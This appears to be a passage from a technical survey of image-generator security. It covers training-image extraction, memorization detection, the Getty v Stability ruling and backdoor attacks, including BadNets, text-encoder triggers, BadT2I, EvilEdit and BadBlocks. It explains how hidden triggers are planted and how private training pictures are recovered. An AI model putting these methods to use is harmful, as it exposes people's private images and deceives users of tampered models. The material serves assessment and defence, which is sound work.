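A classifier gives little information to an attacker who wants to recover its training images. A classifier for CIFAR-10, for example, takes in 3,072 color values and returns ten scores. The attacker can search for an input that maximizes the score of one class, a method known as model inversion. Nasr and colleagues describe the results as representative examples of a class. If the class is one person's face, the attacker may get a rough likeness, but not a particular photograph. The search can also produce an adversarial example, which gets a high score without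 looking like any training image. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a serious obstacle to extraction from classifiers.

A generator outputs a whole image, with 786,432 color values at 512 by 512 pixels, and it is trained to recover training images from noise. An ordinary prompt may make it reproduce a photograph it has memorized. Stable Diffusion, given only the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", produced an almost exact copy of the portrait on that author's Wikipedia page.

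### Extraction and memorization

Nasr and colleagues call a training image $x$ extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive $x$ as input, can get a picture $\hat{x}$ from the model that lies within a set distance of it:

$$\ell(x,\hat{x})\le\delta,\qquad \ell(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the color values of the two pictures on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. For Stable Diffusion the threshold $\delta$ was 0.15, a typical difference of about 38 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Many copies were much closer. The Lotz portrait, for example, had a distance of 0.031, compared with about 0.02 from saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG.

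An image is memorized at level $k$ if it is extractable and at most $k$ training images lie within $\delta$ of it. A low $k$ is more worrying because it is more surprising for a model to reproduce a family photograph that appeared once in its training data than a poster that appeared a thousand times.

This definition is deliberately narrow. Stable Diffusion generates a recognizable picture of Barack Obama when prompted for a photograph of him, but the picture doesn't count because its pixel distance from the nearest training images is more than 0.3. A person may still object to such a picture. Pixel distance can also miss a copy that the model has shifted or recolored.

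The opposite error appeared on the small pictures of CIFAR-10. Even with a threshold of 0.05, nearly all the supposed copies were plain blue skies or green landscapes, which resemble hundreds of training images equally well. Nasr and colleagues therefore switched to a relative distance:

$$\ell_{rel}(\hat{x},x)=\frac{\ell(\hat{x},x)}{\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y\in S}\ell(\hat{x},y)}$$

Here $S$ contains the $n=50$ training images closest to the generated picture, and $\alpha$ is a constant set to 0.5. The value is small only when one training image is much closer to the generated picture than the others in $S$. A picture of blue sky doesn't get a small value, because many training images are about equally close to it. An assessor who reads that a model "copied" a number of images should find out which distance the testers used and look at some of the pairs of generated and training images.

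### The generate-and-filter test

Comparing every possible output with every training image is impractical, so Nasr and colleagues tested only prompts they expected to produce copies. They used CLIP embeddings to find near-duplicates among the 160 million training images of Stable Diffusion v1.4, then took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images as prompts. They generated 500 images per prompt with different random seeds, 175 million in all. Generating the images required only black-box access to the model, but the method assumes that the attacker knows captions from the training data.

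The filter relies on a prompt normally giving a new picture every time. If many of the 500 pictures are nearly identical, the model has probably memorized a training image. The program linked every pair of near-identical pictures and flagged any prompt with a group of at least ten pictures that were all linked to one another. Plain distance again caused false matches, this time between pictures with gray backgrounds, so the program cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles.

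Finally, the researchers compared the flagged pictures with the training data. This step is necessary because a model may produce similar pictures of a simple subject each time without copying anything. It requires access to the training images, which are public for Stable Diffusion. An outsider who tests a closed service can only report that some outputs repeat.

The filter misses images that the model reproduces occasionally. If a training photograph appears in 1 percent of the outputs for its caption, 500 outputs will contain about five copies, and the chance of ten or more is about 3 percent. A popular service might still return that photograph many times a day.

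### Results for Stable Diffusion and Imagen

The distance threshold classified 94 of the images from Stable Diffusion as copies. The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious outputs by eye and report "a further 13" near-copies, for a stated total of 109. Since 94 and 13 make 107, one of these figures must be wrong, and the result supports only a count of about a hundred. The ranking by similarity was reliable at the top, where the first 50 images were all copies.

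Recognizable people were the main subject in 58 percent of the extracted images. Products for sale made up 17 percent and logos or posters 14 percent. About a third of all the extracted images carried an explicit copyright notice that forbade free reuse.

Nasr and colleagues ran the same test on Imagen, Google's unreleased model, with the 1,000 most duplicated prompts. They also tested both models on unusual training images. To find these, they measured the average distance between each training image's CLIP embedding and its 1,000 nearest neighbors, then chose the images with the highest averages.

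| Model | Prompts | Selection | Images extracted | Rate per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 350,000 | Most duplicated | 94 by distance, 109 in all as stated | 0.027 to 0.031% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 10,000 | Most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 1,000 | Most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Imagen | 500 | Most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

The three unusual images that Imagen reproduced are important despite their small number, because each occurred only once in the training data and removing duplicates would not have protected them.

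None of these rates is an average for a whole training set. The researchers chose the prompts where memorization was most likely, so the 0.027 percent rate cannot be applied to all 160 million images to estimate a total of about 43,000 memorized pictures. Dividing 94 by 160 million gives one image in 1.7 million, which is only a lower bound, because they never tried most captions and the filter misses rare copies. By 2023 Webster had found more, collecting at least 500 prompts for which the first version of Stable Diffusion returns a full or partial copy, although his criteria were looser.

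The rates for the two models aren't directly comparable either. Nasr and colleagues conclude from the duplicated prompts that Imagen memorizes far more than Stable Diffusion, but they tried only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts for Imagen and the top 350,000 for Stable Diffusion. If all 94 of Stable Diffusion's copies had come from its own top 1,000, its rate there would have been 9.4 percent, well above Imagen's. The unusual images are a better comparison, and they do suggest that Imagen memorizes more, with three copies from 500 attempts against none from 10,000 for Stable Diffusion.

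### Duplicates, training time and model size

Most of the training images that Stable Diffusion copied occurred at least 100 times in its training data. Even 100 copies make up less than one in a million of its training images, so the duplicates would be easy to overlook. This finding probably exaggerates the role of duplication, because the search began with duplicated images, but an attempt to reproduce 10,000 unusual images failed, which also suggests that duplication matters.

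Imagen has 2 billion parameters (adjustable weights), compared with 890 million for Stable Diffusion, and its developers trained it for longer on a smaller collection of images. Nasr and colleagues blame all three differences, but their comparison can't separate their effects.

The type of model also affects how many training images it copies. On CIFAR-10, the researchers compared diffusion models with generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator that never receives the training images and learns only from a second network's judgment of its pictures. In a million pictures from each, one diffusion model produced 301 copies and an adversarial network of equal quality produced 150. Some images seem vulnerable whatever the model. Diffusion models reproduced 1,280 training images and an adversarial network reproduced 361, with 244 images common to both sets, compared with about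 ten expected by chance.

The obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before training. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained again, the number of copies fell 23 percent, from 1,280 to 986. This estimate is rough because the 1,280 copies came from 16 models combined, while the paper describes the later run as a single model. The researchers expect a larger benefit for models like Stable Diffusion, where duplication and copying were more closely linked, but they didn't retrain one to test this. Many dataset builders remove only items with the same web address and caption. Comparing CLIP embeddings would also catch near-duplicates, such as the same poster photographed for two shops.

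Differential privacy would also protect unduplicated images, but in these experiments training with it on CIFAR-10 failed even at a privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ of about 50, which is far too large to give a useful privacy guarantee. Do and Alabi later succeeded with 1,000 portraits, which shows that the method can work on a small scale.

Developers can also measure memorization with canaries, artificial images that they add to the training data. They create a pool of random noise pictures, train the model on some of them, and check how much lower its loss is on those than on the rest. In one experiment, some canaries reached the highest measurable memorization score after being added only twice. The test needs only one trained model, which makes it affordable for a clinic. But random noise looks nothing like a photograph of skin, so a low score for canaries doesn't rule out that the model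 memorized patients' pictures.

### Recognizing a memorized prompt during generation

An operator may want to block a copied training image before the user sees it, but generating hundreds of pictures for every prompt to check for copying would be far too slow. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found a signal of memorization that is available from the first denoising step.

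At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise twice, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference so that the picture follows the text. For ordinary prompts the difference is modest and the random start largely determines the layout. For a memorized prompt, the text pulls every random start towards the same image, so the difference is large. The detection score is its average size over $T$ steps:

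$$d=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,e_\emptyset)\right\|_2$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, $e_p$ is the embedding of the prompt, and $e_\emptyset$ is the embedding of the empty prompt. A high score indicates memorization, although the comparison is backwards in one sentence of the paper.

Wen and colleagues tested the score on 500 of Webster's prompts and on 2,000 others that they assumed the model had not memorized. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the score detected 76 percent of the memorized prompts in 0.2 seconds using only the first step of generating a single picture, and 94 percent in about 2 seconds using the first ten steps. The search for groups of similar outputs detected 52 percent in 40 seconds, using 16 pictures and an improved measure of similarity.

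As with membership tests, most alarms will be false if true cases are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is memorized, the ten-step test would flag about 94 memorized prompts and 10,000 others in every million. That error rate is acceptable when an alarm only makes the program generate a different picture, but an alarm would be a poor reason to suspend a user.

Wen and colleagues also use the score to find the words responsible for a copy, by computing how strongly each token influences the score. When they changed the two most influential tokens, the copy often disappeared, while much larger changes elsewhere had little effect. Some of these tokens were symbols or trivial words that nobody would have picked by hand, which may explain why lists of banned words work badly. Midjourney blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to prevent imitations of a famous photograph of an Afghan girl, but users could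 still get them with other words. Instead of blocking prompts, Wen and colleagues adjust the prompt's embedding slightly until the score falls, then generate the picture. Developers can also use the score during training to leave out pairs of images and captions that the model is starting to memorize.

### Autoregressive models

All of this depends on noise, which purely autoregressive models don't use. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 models from three families. VAR predicts a whole grid of image codes at a time, from coarse to fine, while RAR predicts one code at a time. MAR is a hybrid that uses a small diffusion model to produce each piece. All 11 models were trained on ImageNet, and most comparisons were with eight diffusion models trained on the same images.

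For the membership test, the researchers computed the probability the model gives each piece of an image, once with the correct class ("wine bottle") and once with no class. They fed the differences into tests that others designed for language models. For MAR, which gives no such probabilities, they used its diffusion loss. They drew 10,000 members from ImageNet's training set and 10,000 non-members from its validation set.

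They also ran a combined test on groups of images, similar in purpose to the CDI method for diffusion models. It measures how many images an owner needs before the average score differs from that of non-members at the 1 percent significance level.

| Model | Parameters | Members found at 1% false positives | Images needed for the combined test | Training images reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR-d30 | 2.1 billion | 94.6% | 4 | 698 |
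| RAR-XXL | 1.5 billion | 49.8% | 8 | 36 |
| MAR-H, with a diffusion part | 0.94 billion | 3.4% | 300 | 5 |
| VAR-CLIP, guided by text | About 0.3 billion | 6.1% | 50 | Not reported |
| Diffusion models on ImageNet | 0.4 to 1.1 billion | At most 6.4% | At least 200 | Not tested |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, tested by Nasr and colleagues | 0.89 billion | Not comparable | Not comparable | 94 by distance |

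Model size explains part of the contrast between 94.6 and 6.4 percent. SiT-XL/2, the diffusion model with the highest figure (6.4 percent), has 675 million parameters. A VAR model with 600 million reached 9.3 percent, only slightly more. The gap is clearer at about a billion parameters, where VAR and RAR reached 25 to 26 percent, compared with at most 6.4 percent for diffusion models. MAR-H is nearly as large but reached only 3.4 percent, which supports the view of Kowalczuk and colleagues that its diffusion part limits the leak.

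The four RAR models isolate the effect of size better than the comparison of Imagen with Stable Diffusion does, because all four trained for 400 passes over the same data. The share of training images identified as members rose from 4.3 percent for the smallest model, with 261 million parameters, to 49.8 percent for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest that autoregressive models leak more because they output explicit probabilities, which diffusion models don't, and because each image gives them many separate prediction tasks during training. Each predicted piece also gives the attacker somewhat independent evidence. To check that the gap wasn't due to better attacks, they applied one simple loss test to all the models. It found 5.0 percent of members for VAR-d30 and 5.7 percent for RAR-XXL, but did no better than guessing on diffusion models. This check is weaker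 than it looks because it used a random noise step and only one noise draw per image, and membership tests on CIFAR-10 had shown how much both choices matter for diffusion models.

The extraction figures require even more care because they cover only the training images the model predicted best. The researchers fed each complete training image into the model, measured how well it predicted each piece from the preceding ones, and kept the five best-predicted images in each of 1,000 classes. They then gave the model the opening pieces of these 5,000 images and let it complete the rest. A result counted as a copy if it scored at least 0.75 on SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies despite changes such as a color shift. VAR-d30 reproduced 698 of the 5,000 images, or 14 percent. The method produced no copies of validation images, so the copies come from memory.

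However, this isn't extraction under Nasr and colleagues' definition, because the procedure receives the training image as input. In their most similar experiment, they hid the left half of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and had a diffusion model fill it in. The results were much closer to the originals when the model had trained on those pictures. An attacker who had half of a photograph could use either method to recover the other half, but someone who could only enter text prompts couldn't.

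Kowalczuk and colleagues compare their 698 images from 5,000 attempts with "just 50" from 175 million for Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues found those 50 before their first false alarm, and at least 94 in total. More importantly, they extracted the 94 using captions alone, from a model trained on over a hundred times as many images as the one that yielded the 698. The Kowalczuk study shows that large autoregressive models can store many training images in recoverable form, but it does not show that a user is more likely to receive one by accident.

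The study is also weak evidence about commercial products. VAR-CLIP was the only model in it that takes text prompts. It leaked 6.1 percent of members, compared with 3.1 percent for the version of the same size without text. The researchers couldn't test larger text-to-image models such as Infinity because the developers hadn't fully disclosed the training data. The ImageNet models had trained for hundreds of passes over their data, the same over-training that CopyMark criticizes in tests of diffusion models. Adding noise to the outputs protected VAR and RAR only when it also made their pictures substantially worse.

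### Fine-tuned models

Many people fine-tune a large model on a handful of pictures and publish the result to share a drawing style or a character. Websites such as Civitai and Hugging Face host tens of thousands of these models. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents FineXtract, an attack meant to recover the pictures by comparing the fine-tuned model with the public model it came from.

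They assume that fine-tuning moves the model part of the way from its old distribution of pictures, $p_\theta$, towards that of the private pictures, $q$:

$$p_{\theta'}(x)\propto p_\theta(x)^{1-\lambda}\,q(x)^{\lambda}$$

$\theta'$ stands for the new weights, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for how far the model has moved. Because a diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log-probability, taking logarithms and solving for $q$ gives a prediction that aims at the private pictures:

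$$\epsilon_q=\epsilon_{\theta'}+(w-1)\,(\epsilon_{\theta'}-\epsilon_\theta),\qquad w=1/\lambda$$

The attack pushes the model's predictions further in the direction that fine-tuning moved them. With $w=3$, it adds twice the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' predictions. A refined version also uses the training caption. For each image to be recovered, the attacker generates 50 pictures, groups similar ones, and takes the most central picture of each group.

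The table gives the average percentage of training images recovered. An image counts as recovered if its SSCD similarity is above 0.7 under the strict standard, or above 0.6 under the loose one. The two usual ways to fine-tune are DreamBooth, which changes most of the weights, and LoRA, which trains small added layers.

| Training pictures | Method | Loose match | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
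| Ten paintings by one artist | DreamBooth | 22% | 6% |
| Ten paintings by one artist | LoRA | 5% | 1% |
| Four to six photographs of one object | DreamBooth | 45% | 25% |
| Four to six photographs of one object | LoRA | 18% | 4% |
| Published models from Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 38% | 13% |
| Published models from Hugging Face | LoRA | 11% | 2% |

FineXtract's reported success rate of about 20 percent in most cases holds only by the loose standard. By the strict one, four of the six results are 6 percent or lower. Still, 25 percent of four to six photographs is about one photograph per model, and even one recovered picture may matter to the person in it. The results for published models come from only ten examples whose training pictures were available for checking.

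FineXtract needs the weights of both models, so it threatens people who publish a fine-tuned model more than a clinic that only lets users send prompts to its model. It also assumes the attacker knows the captions, though the attacker can partly reconstruct them from the weights, and it works less well as the number of training pictures grows. In one test, heavily distorting the training pictures cut the loose rate from 35 percent to 8 or 3 percent, depending on the method, but the fine-tuned models then drew distorted pictures too. The clinic would be safer using LoRA, keeping the weights private, and running this attack on its own model before anyone else can.

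### Steering generation towards training images

FineXtract requires an earlier version of the model for comparison. The attack by Mei and colleagues needs only one model and uses a membership test to steer generation. At selected denoising steps, it estimates the finished picture, computes the PIA membership score for it, and uses the score's gradient to push the picture towards one that the test would classify as a training image. The attack requires white-box access.

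As with extraction from classifiers, optimizing a picture to pass a membership test can produce one that passes but has poor detail and matches nothing in the training data. To avoid this, Mei and colleagues average the gradient over four altered versions of the picture, with changed colors, a different size, a shift and a missing patch. A copy of a training image should still pass the test after these changes, but an adversarial pattern usually won't. On CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 141 images with this step and 18 without it.

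For Stable Diffusion v1.5, the attack recovered 27 training images from 250,000 generated pictures. Two versions of the older generate-and-filter method recovered 7 and 5 from the same number. PIA had identified almost none of this model's training images in CopyMark, yet it can evidently guide an attacker to a few. This is probably because the model retains a strong trace of a small number of images but hardly any trace of most, so an average over random training images hides the few strong traces.

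The size of the improvement is uncertain. On CIFAR-10, the older method found 55 images. The new one found 141 when it used all four alterations and split each run into four branches, but only 57 to 73 when it used one or two alterations, or one, two or eight branches. Much of the advantage depends on one combination of settings, which might not be the best for another model. A developer who runs the attack should try several combinations before concluding from a low count that the model reproduces few of its training images.

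### Rulings on whether a model contains its training images

In November 2025 the High Court in London decided a case that the photograph agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the remaining copyright question was whether importing and distributing the model in the United Kingdom amounted to secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies. Wilkins (2025) reports in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the court accepted that an "article" in copyright law can be intangible. Model weights could therefore qualify in principle.

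Getty lost on the next point, as Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion doesn't infringe in this way because the model does not hold or reproduce any copyrighted works and never has, according to Castanet's *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*. Her finding answers a legal question about the weights, on the evidence in that case, so it need not contradict the experiments in which researchers recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion. Nasr and colleagues caution that their definition covers only whether a model can be made to output near-copies, and that lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether such a model "contains" its data.

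The court also did not decide whether Stable Diffusion's pictures infringe copyright, because Getty withdrew that claim at the end of the trial. Getty had supported it with an example of a photograph and an allegedly similar output. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty explained that Stability had agreed to block the relevant prompts. Getty also dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. The judge did find some trademark infringement, because Getty's watermark appeared in certain generated pictures, but she could not establish that this was widespread. A watermark can recur because it appears on many training images, so it suggests that the model memorized a detail but does not prove that the rest of the picture is a copy.

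The copyright ruling may not be final, because in December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy to have been made. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, and the tracker in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. Getty has a separate suit against Stability in the United States, where most of the training took place.

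## How a hidden trigger is planted in an image generator

The tests described so far use a model as its developers made it, but a backdoor attacker changes the model before the victim receives it. Backdoor methods began with classifiers, and most of those for image generators follow the same plan. The attacker trains the model to respond in a chosen way to inputs that contain the trigger, while keeping its behavior on all other inputs the same.

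### Backdoors in classifiers

Gu and colleagues first planted backdoors in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied some training images, changed the copies' labels, and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy. They then trained the network on the originals and copies together. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They repeated the attack for all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. When the bright pixel was present, the network gave the attacker's label in at least 99.91 percent of cases. Its error rate on ordinary digits, originally about 0.5 percent, rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when altered images made up only 10 percent of the training data.

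The customer usually specifies the design of the network, so the attacker can't add a separate trigger detector and has to train the existing weights to detect the trigger. Gu and colleagues found where this happened in their networks. In the digit networks, filters in the first layer responded to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in a later layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture, so tests on ordinary signs miss them. The other neurons behaved as usual.

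The table gives the results for traffic signs, where the attack was meant to turn stop signs into speed limit signs.

| Sticker | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limit signs | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean network) | Not applicable | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
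| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of less than 1 percent, but with the bomb sticker as the trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs fell by 12 points. A customer with a clean network for comparison might have noticed this drop by checking each type of sign separately. The backdoor also worked outside the dataset. The network classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

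In the paper's last experiment, a customer downloads the backdoored American network and retrains it for Swedish signs on clean pictures, keeping the early layers and training the final ones from scratch. The new network correctly classified 74.9 percent of ordinary signs but only 61.6 percent of signs with the sticker. A network retrained from a clean American one classified 70.2 percent of the stickered signs correctly, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form, causing extra errors. The 25 percent drop in the paper's abstract comes from a strengthened version, in which the attacker multiplied the weights feeding the trigger neurons by 20 before releasing the network. This also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68.3 percent.

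### A backdoor in the text encoder

An attacker has more options when planting a backdoor in a generator than in a classifier. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks on generators, points out that a classifier's backdoor can only produce one of a limited set of labels, while a generator's can replace an object, change the style or insert a patch. The attacker can also choose which of the generator's several components to alter.

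Struppek and colleagues chose the text encoder and left everything else in Stable Diffusion v1.4 untouched. Like the group's repair for homoglyphs, their method trains one copy of the encoder, the student $\tilde{E}$, against a fixed copy, the teacher $E$. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\big(E(w),\tilde{E}(w)\big)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X}d\big(E(y_t),\tilde{E}(v\oplus t)\big)$$

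Here $w$ is a clean prompt, $v\oplus t$ is a prompt containing the trigger $t$, $y_t$ is the attacker's target text, and $X'$ and $X$ are the two batches of prompts. The distance $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, and $\beta$, set to 0.1, weights the second term. Minimizing the first term trains the student to give clean prompts the same embeddings as the teacher does, and minimizing the second trains it to give triggered prompts the teacher's embedding of the target text.

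Training needs both terms to make the student distinguish prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. With only the first term, the student would remain a copy of the teacher. If trained only on the second, it could achieve a perfect score by giving every prompt the target's embedding, and the victim would notice from the first image.

Planting the trigger requires no images, and the rest of the model works as usual. If someone types "a boat on a lake" with a Cyrillic "o", the U-Net may receive the embedding of a text about the singer Rick Astley and draw him instead.

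The backdoor can have one of two kinds of target. In a whole-prompt backdoor, $y_t$ is one fixed description, and the user's own words should have no effect. In an attribute backdoor, $y_t$ is the user's prompt with the attacker's attribute in place of the word containing the trigger. For example, adding a word with a Cyrillic "a" to a prompt might produce the requested scene in black and white. Attribute backdoors are harder to notice because the picture still fits most of the prompt. The group also used the plain word "male" as a trigger, so every prompt with that word acquired an extra attribute.

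Planting one whole-prompt backdoor took about 100 seconds on one V100, a data-center graphics processor from 2017. Replacing a single character in a prompt was usually enough to trigger it. The researchers also planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger. As the number of whole-prompt backdoors grew, the embeddings of triggered prompts were further from their targets and those of clean prompts shifted slightly from their original positions, though the triggered images still matched the targets. Attribute backdoors showed no such decline. With either type, the encoder remained nearly as good as before at helping CLIP classify ordinary photographs.

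Struppek and colleagues moved an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search program without adapting it. They sent the same query 32 times, changing only the trigger character, and each search returned pictures close to that trigger's target. An assessor who finds a backdoored encoder should therefore check every product that uses it.

The researchers reported that some whole-prompt backdoors left traces of the user's request in the picture, and that removing these traces required changing more than one character in the prompt. Attribute backdoors sometimes failed on subjects with a distinctive look, such as celebrities. The experiments covered only CLIP and Stable Diffusion, although the researchers expected other encoders to be equally vulnerable. *Tuning Just Enough* examines that question in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses several encoders. It also criticizes a later method for editing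 the encoder's weights because that method, too, was tested mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

The attacker needs the weights of the clean encoder, which anyone can download, and a way to get the altered copy to a victim. The group didn't measure what happens if the victim trains the encoder further. Fine-tuning only the U-Net leaves the altered encoder unchanged, so it would be a poor way to remove this backdoor.

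### Poisoned pictures and captions

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the denoising network, or U-Net. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) present one such method, BadT2I, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. BadT2I leaves the text encoder unchanged and trains the U-Net on altered pairs of pictures and captions. The trigger is a zero-width space, a character that takes up no room on the screen.

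BadT2I has three versions. The pixel backdoor puts a fixed patch in the top left corner of the generated image, the object backdoor replaces one object with another, and the style backdoor applies a style such as watercolor. The pixel backdoor is the closest to *BadNets*. The attacker adds the patch to training images and the trigger to their captions, and the U-Net learns to associate the two through the usual noise-prediction loss.

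The object version relies on a clean copy of the U-Net. To turn dogs into cats, it takes pictures of cats and minimizes

$$L_{obj}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_{dog}^{*})\big)-\hat{\epsilon}\big(z_t,t,\tau(y_{cat})\big)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is a cat picture with noise added at step $t$, $y_{cat}$ is its true caption, and $y_{dog}^{*}$ is the same caption with "cat" changed to "dog" and the trigger inserted. The clean U-Net, $\hat{\epsilon}$, predicts the noise from the true caption, and the U-Net being trained, $\epsilon_\theta$, must make the same prediction from $y_{dog}^{*}$. A second term, computed on dog pictures with their own captions, trains $\epsilon_\theta$ to match $\hat{\epsilon}$ when there is no trigger. The attack needed only 250 pictures of each animal. The model also learned more than a word substitution, since a triggered prompt for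 a puppy produced a kitten, although the word "puppy" never appeared in training.

| Type of backdoor | Success rate | FID on clean prompts (12.97 before the attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel, three different patches | 88.5 to 98.8% | 13.00 to 13.44 |
| Object, dog to cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Object, motorbike to bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Style, three different styles | 60.1 to 75.7% | 13.16 to 13.25 |

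A fixed patch was easier to plant than a change of meaning and took 2,000 training steps instead of 8,000, but it is also the change a user would notice most easily. Zhai and colleagues trained their own classifiers to decide whether each attack had succeeded, so the success rates depend on those classifiers.

Zhai and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training, because the object and style versions need a special loss and a clean copy of the network. Leaving pictures on the web would not be enough for those versions, despite the word "poisoning" in the paper's title. The attacker might be a firm that trains models for others, or someone who republishes a public model. An outsider who can only supply data could at most attempt something like the simple pixel version, and would need a substantial share of the training set. If that share were the 10 percent that worked for Gu and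 colleagues, it would mean 16 million of the 160 million images behind Stable Diffusion v1.4, but only two pictures for someone who fine-tunes on twenty from the web. The experiments don't establish the smallest share that would work. Nightshade, a tool for artists, does work through altered images alone, but it targets ordinary words rather than a secret trigger.

When Zhai and colleagues used a trigger made of common words, "I love diffusion", prompts containing only some of those words also produced the patch. They solved this by also training the model to behave normally on incomplete and misplaced versions of the phrase. An attacker may not have taken this step, so if an unexplained oddity appears only when a prompt contains a certain common word, it is worth investigating.

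The pixel backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures. Fine-tuning on normal pictures with the trigger in their captions removed the backdoor, quickly when the trigger was at the start of the caption and slowly when it was at random positions. A victim would have to know the trigger to do this. Zhai and colleagues didn't repeat the test for object or style backdoors.

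### Editing the weights directly

Training isn't strictly necessary. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, plant a backdoor by calculating new values for two kinds of matrix in the cross-attention layers, those that turn the encoded text into keys and values. For each such matrix $W$ they look for a replacement $W^*$ that solves

$$W^*=\arg\min_{W'}\;\|W'c_{tr}-Wc_{ta}\|_2^2+\lambda\|W'-W\|_F^2$$

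Here $c_{tr}$ and $c_{ta}$ are the embeddings of the trigger and the target. The first term makes the altered matrix map the trigger to the output that the original matrix gives for the target. The second term, the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries, keeps the edit small.

A formula gives the exact minimum, so the attacker needs no training data. The effect is easiest to follow when the trigger is a single vector. With $s=\|c_{tr}\|_2^2$, the minimum satisfies

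$$W^*c_{tr}=\frac{s\,Wc_{ta}+\lambda\,Wc_{tr}}{s+\lambda}$$

The trigger's new key or value is a weighted average of its old one and the target's, and when $\lambda$ is small, it is nearly equal to the target's. Keys and values don't change for embeddings at right angles to the trigger's, so most prompts are hardly affected. They do change for embeddings that resemble the trigger's. If "beautiful cat" is the trigger and "gun" the target, "cat" alone might start to produce odd pictures. Wang and colleagues therefore add a list of protected words whose keys and values must not change.

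The edit takes one second on a consumer graphics card and changes 2.2 percent of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded up to 100 percent of the time, and up to 90 percent after the victim fine-tuned all the weights for 1,500 steps. The attacker needs the model's weights and a way to distribute the edited copy.

In one of their examples, the altered model draws a speed limit sign when the prompt asks for a stop sign. Developers sometimes use generated images to enlarge a training set. If they used these without checking them, they would teach a traffic-sign classifier the wrong label, and the classifier could then misread real signs that nobody had put a sticker on.

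*BadBlocks* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) still trains the model, but only a few layers of it. The method poisons captioned pictures and trains 18 million of the model's 1,066 million parameters, in the part of the U-Net that builds the image up from coarse to fine. On three models, including Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, the attack succeeded more than 99.8 percent of the time. FID worsened from 17.98 to 18.78 on v1.5 and improved on the other two models. The attacker must control the fine-tuning. When less than 10 percent of the training data was poisoned, the target images lost detail. Training more blocks in the same part of the U-Net didn't reliably help and sometimes weakened the backdoor.

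The savings claimed for BadBlocks are less certain than its success. Wu and colleagues report that the text-encoder attack took 3.2 hours to process 20,000 samples, but Struppek and colleagues processed about 19,000 prompts with theirs in 100 seconds. Wu and colleagues also report that a conventional attack on the U-Net worsened FID by 73 percent, whereas the largest rise for BadT2I was under 4 percent. They probably compared BadBlocks with slower and cruder versions of these attacks than the originals. They do not report testing whether the backdoor survives later fine-tuning.

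An attacker can also put the backdoor in an add-on instead of a complete model. According to *T2IShield* (2024), the VillanDiffusion attack plants its trigger in LoRA layers. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2024) plants a backdoor by misusing the methods that teach a model a new object from a few pictures. It found that a newly coined word made a better trigger than an existing one. Someone who has checked the main model may still load such an add-on without checking it.

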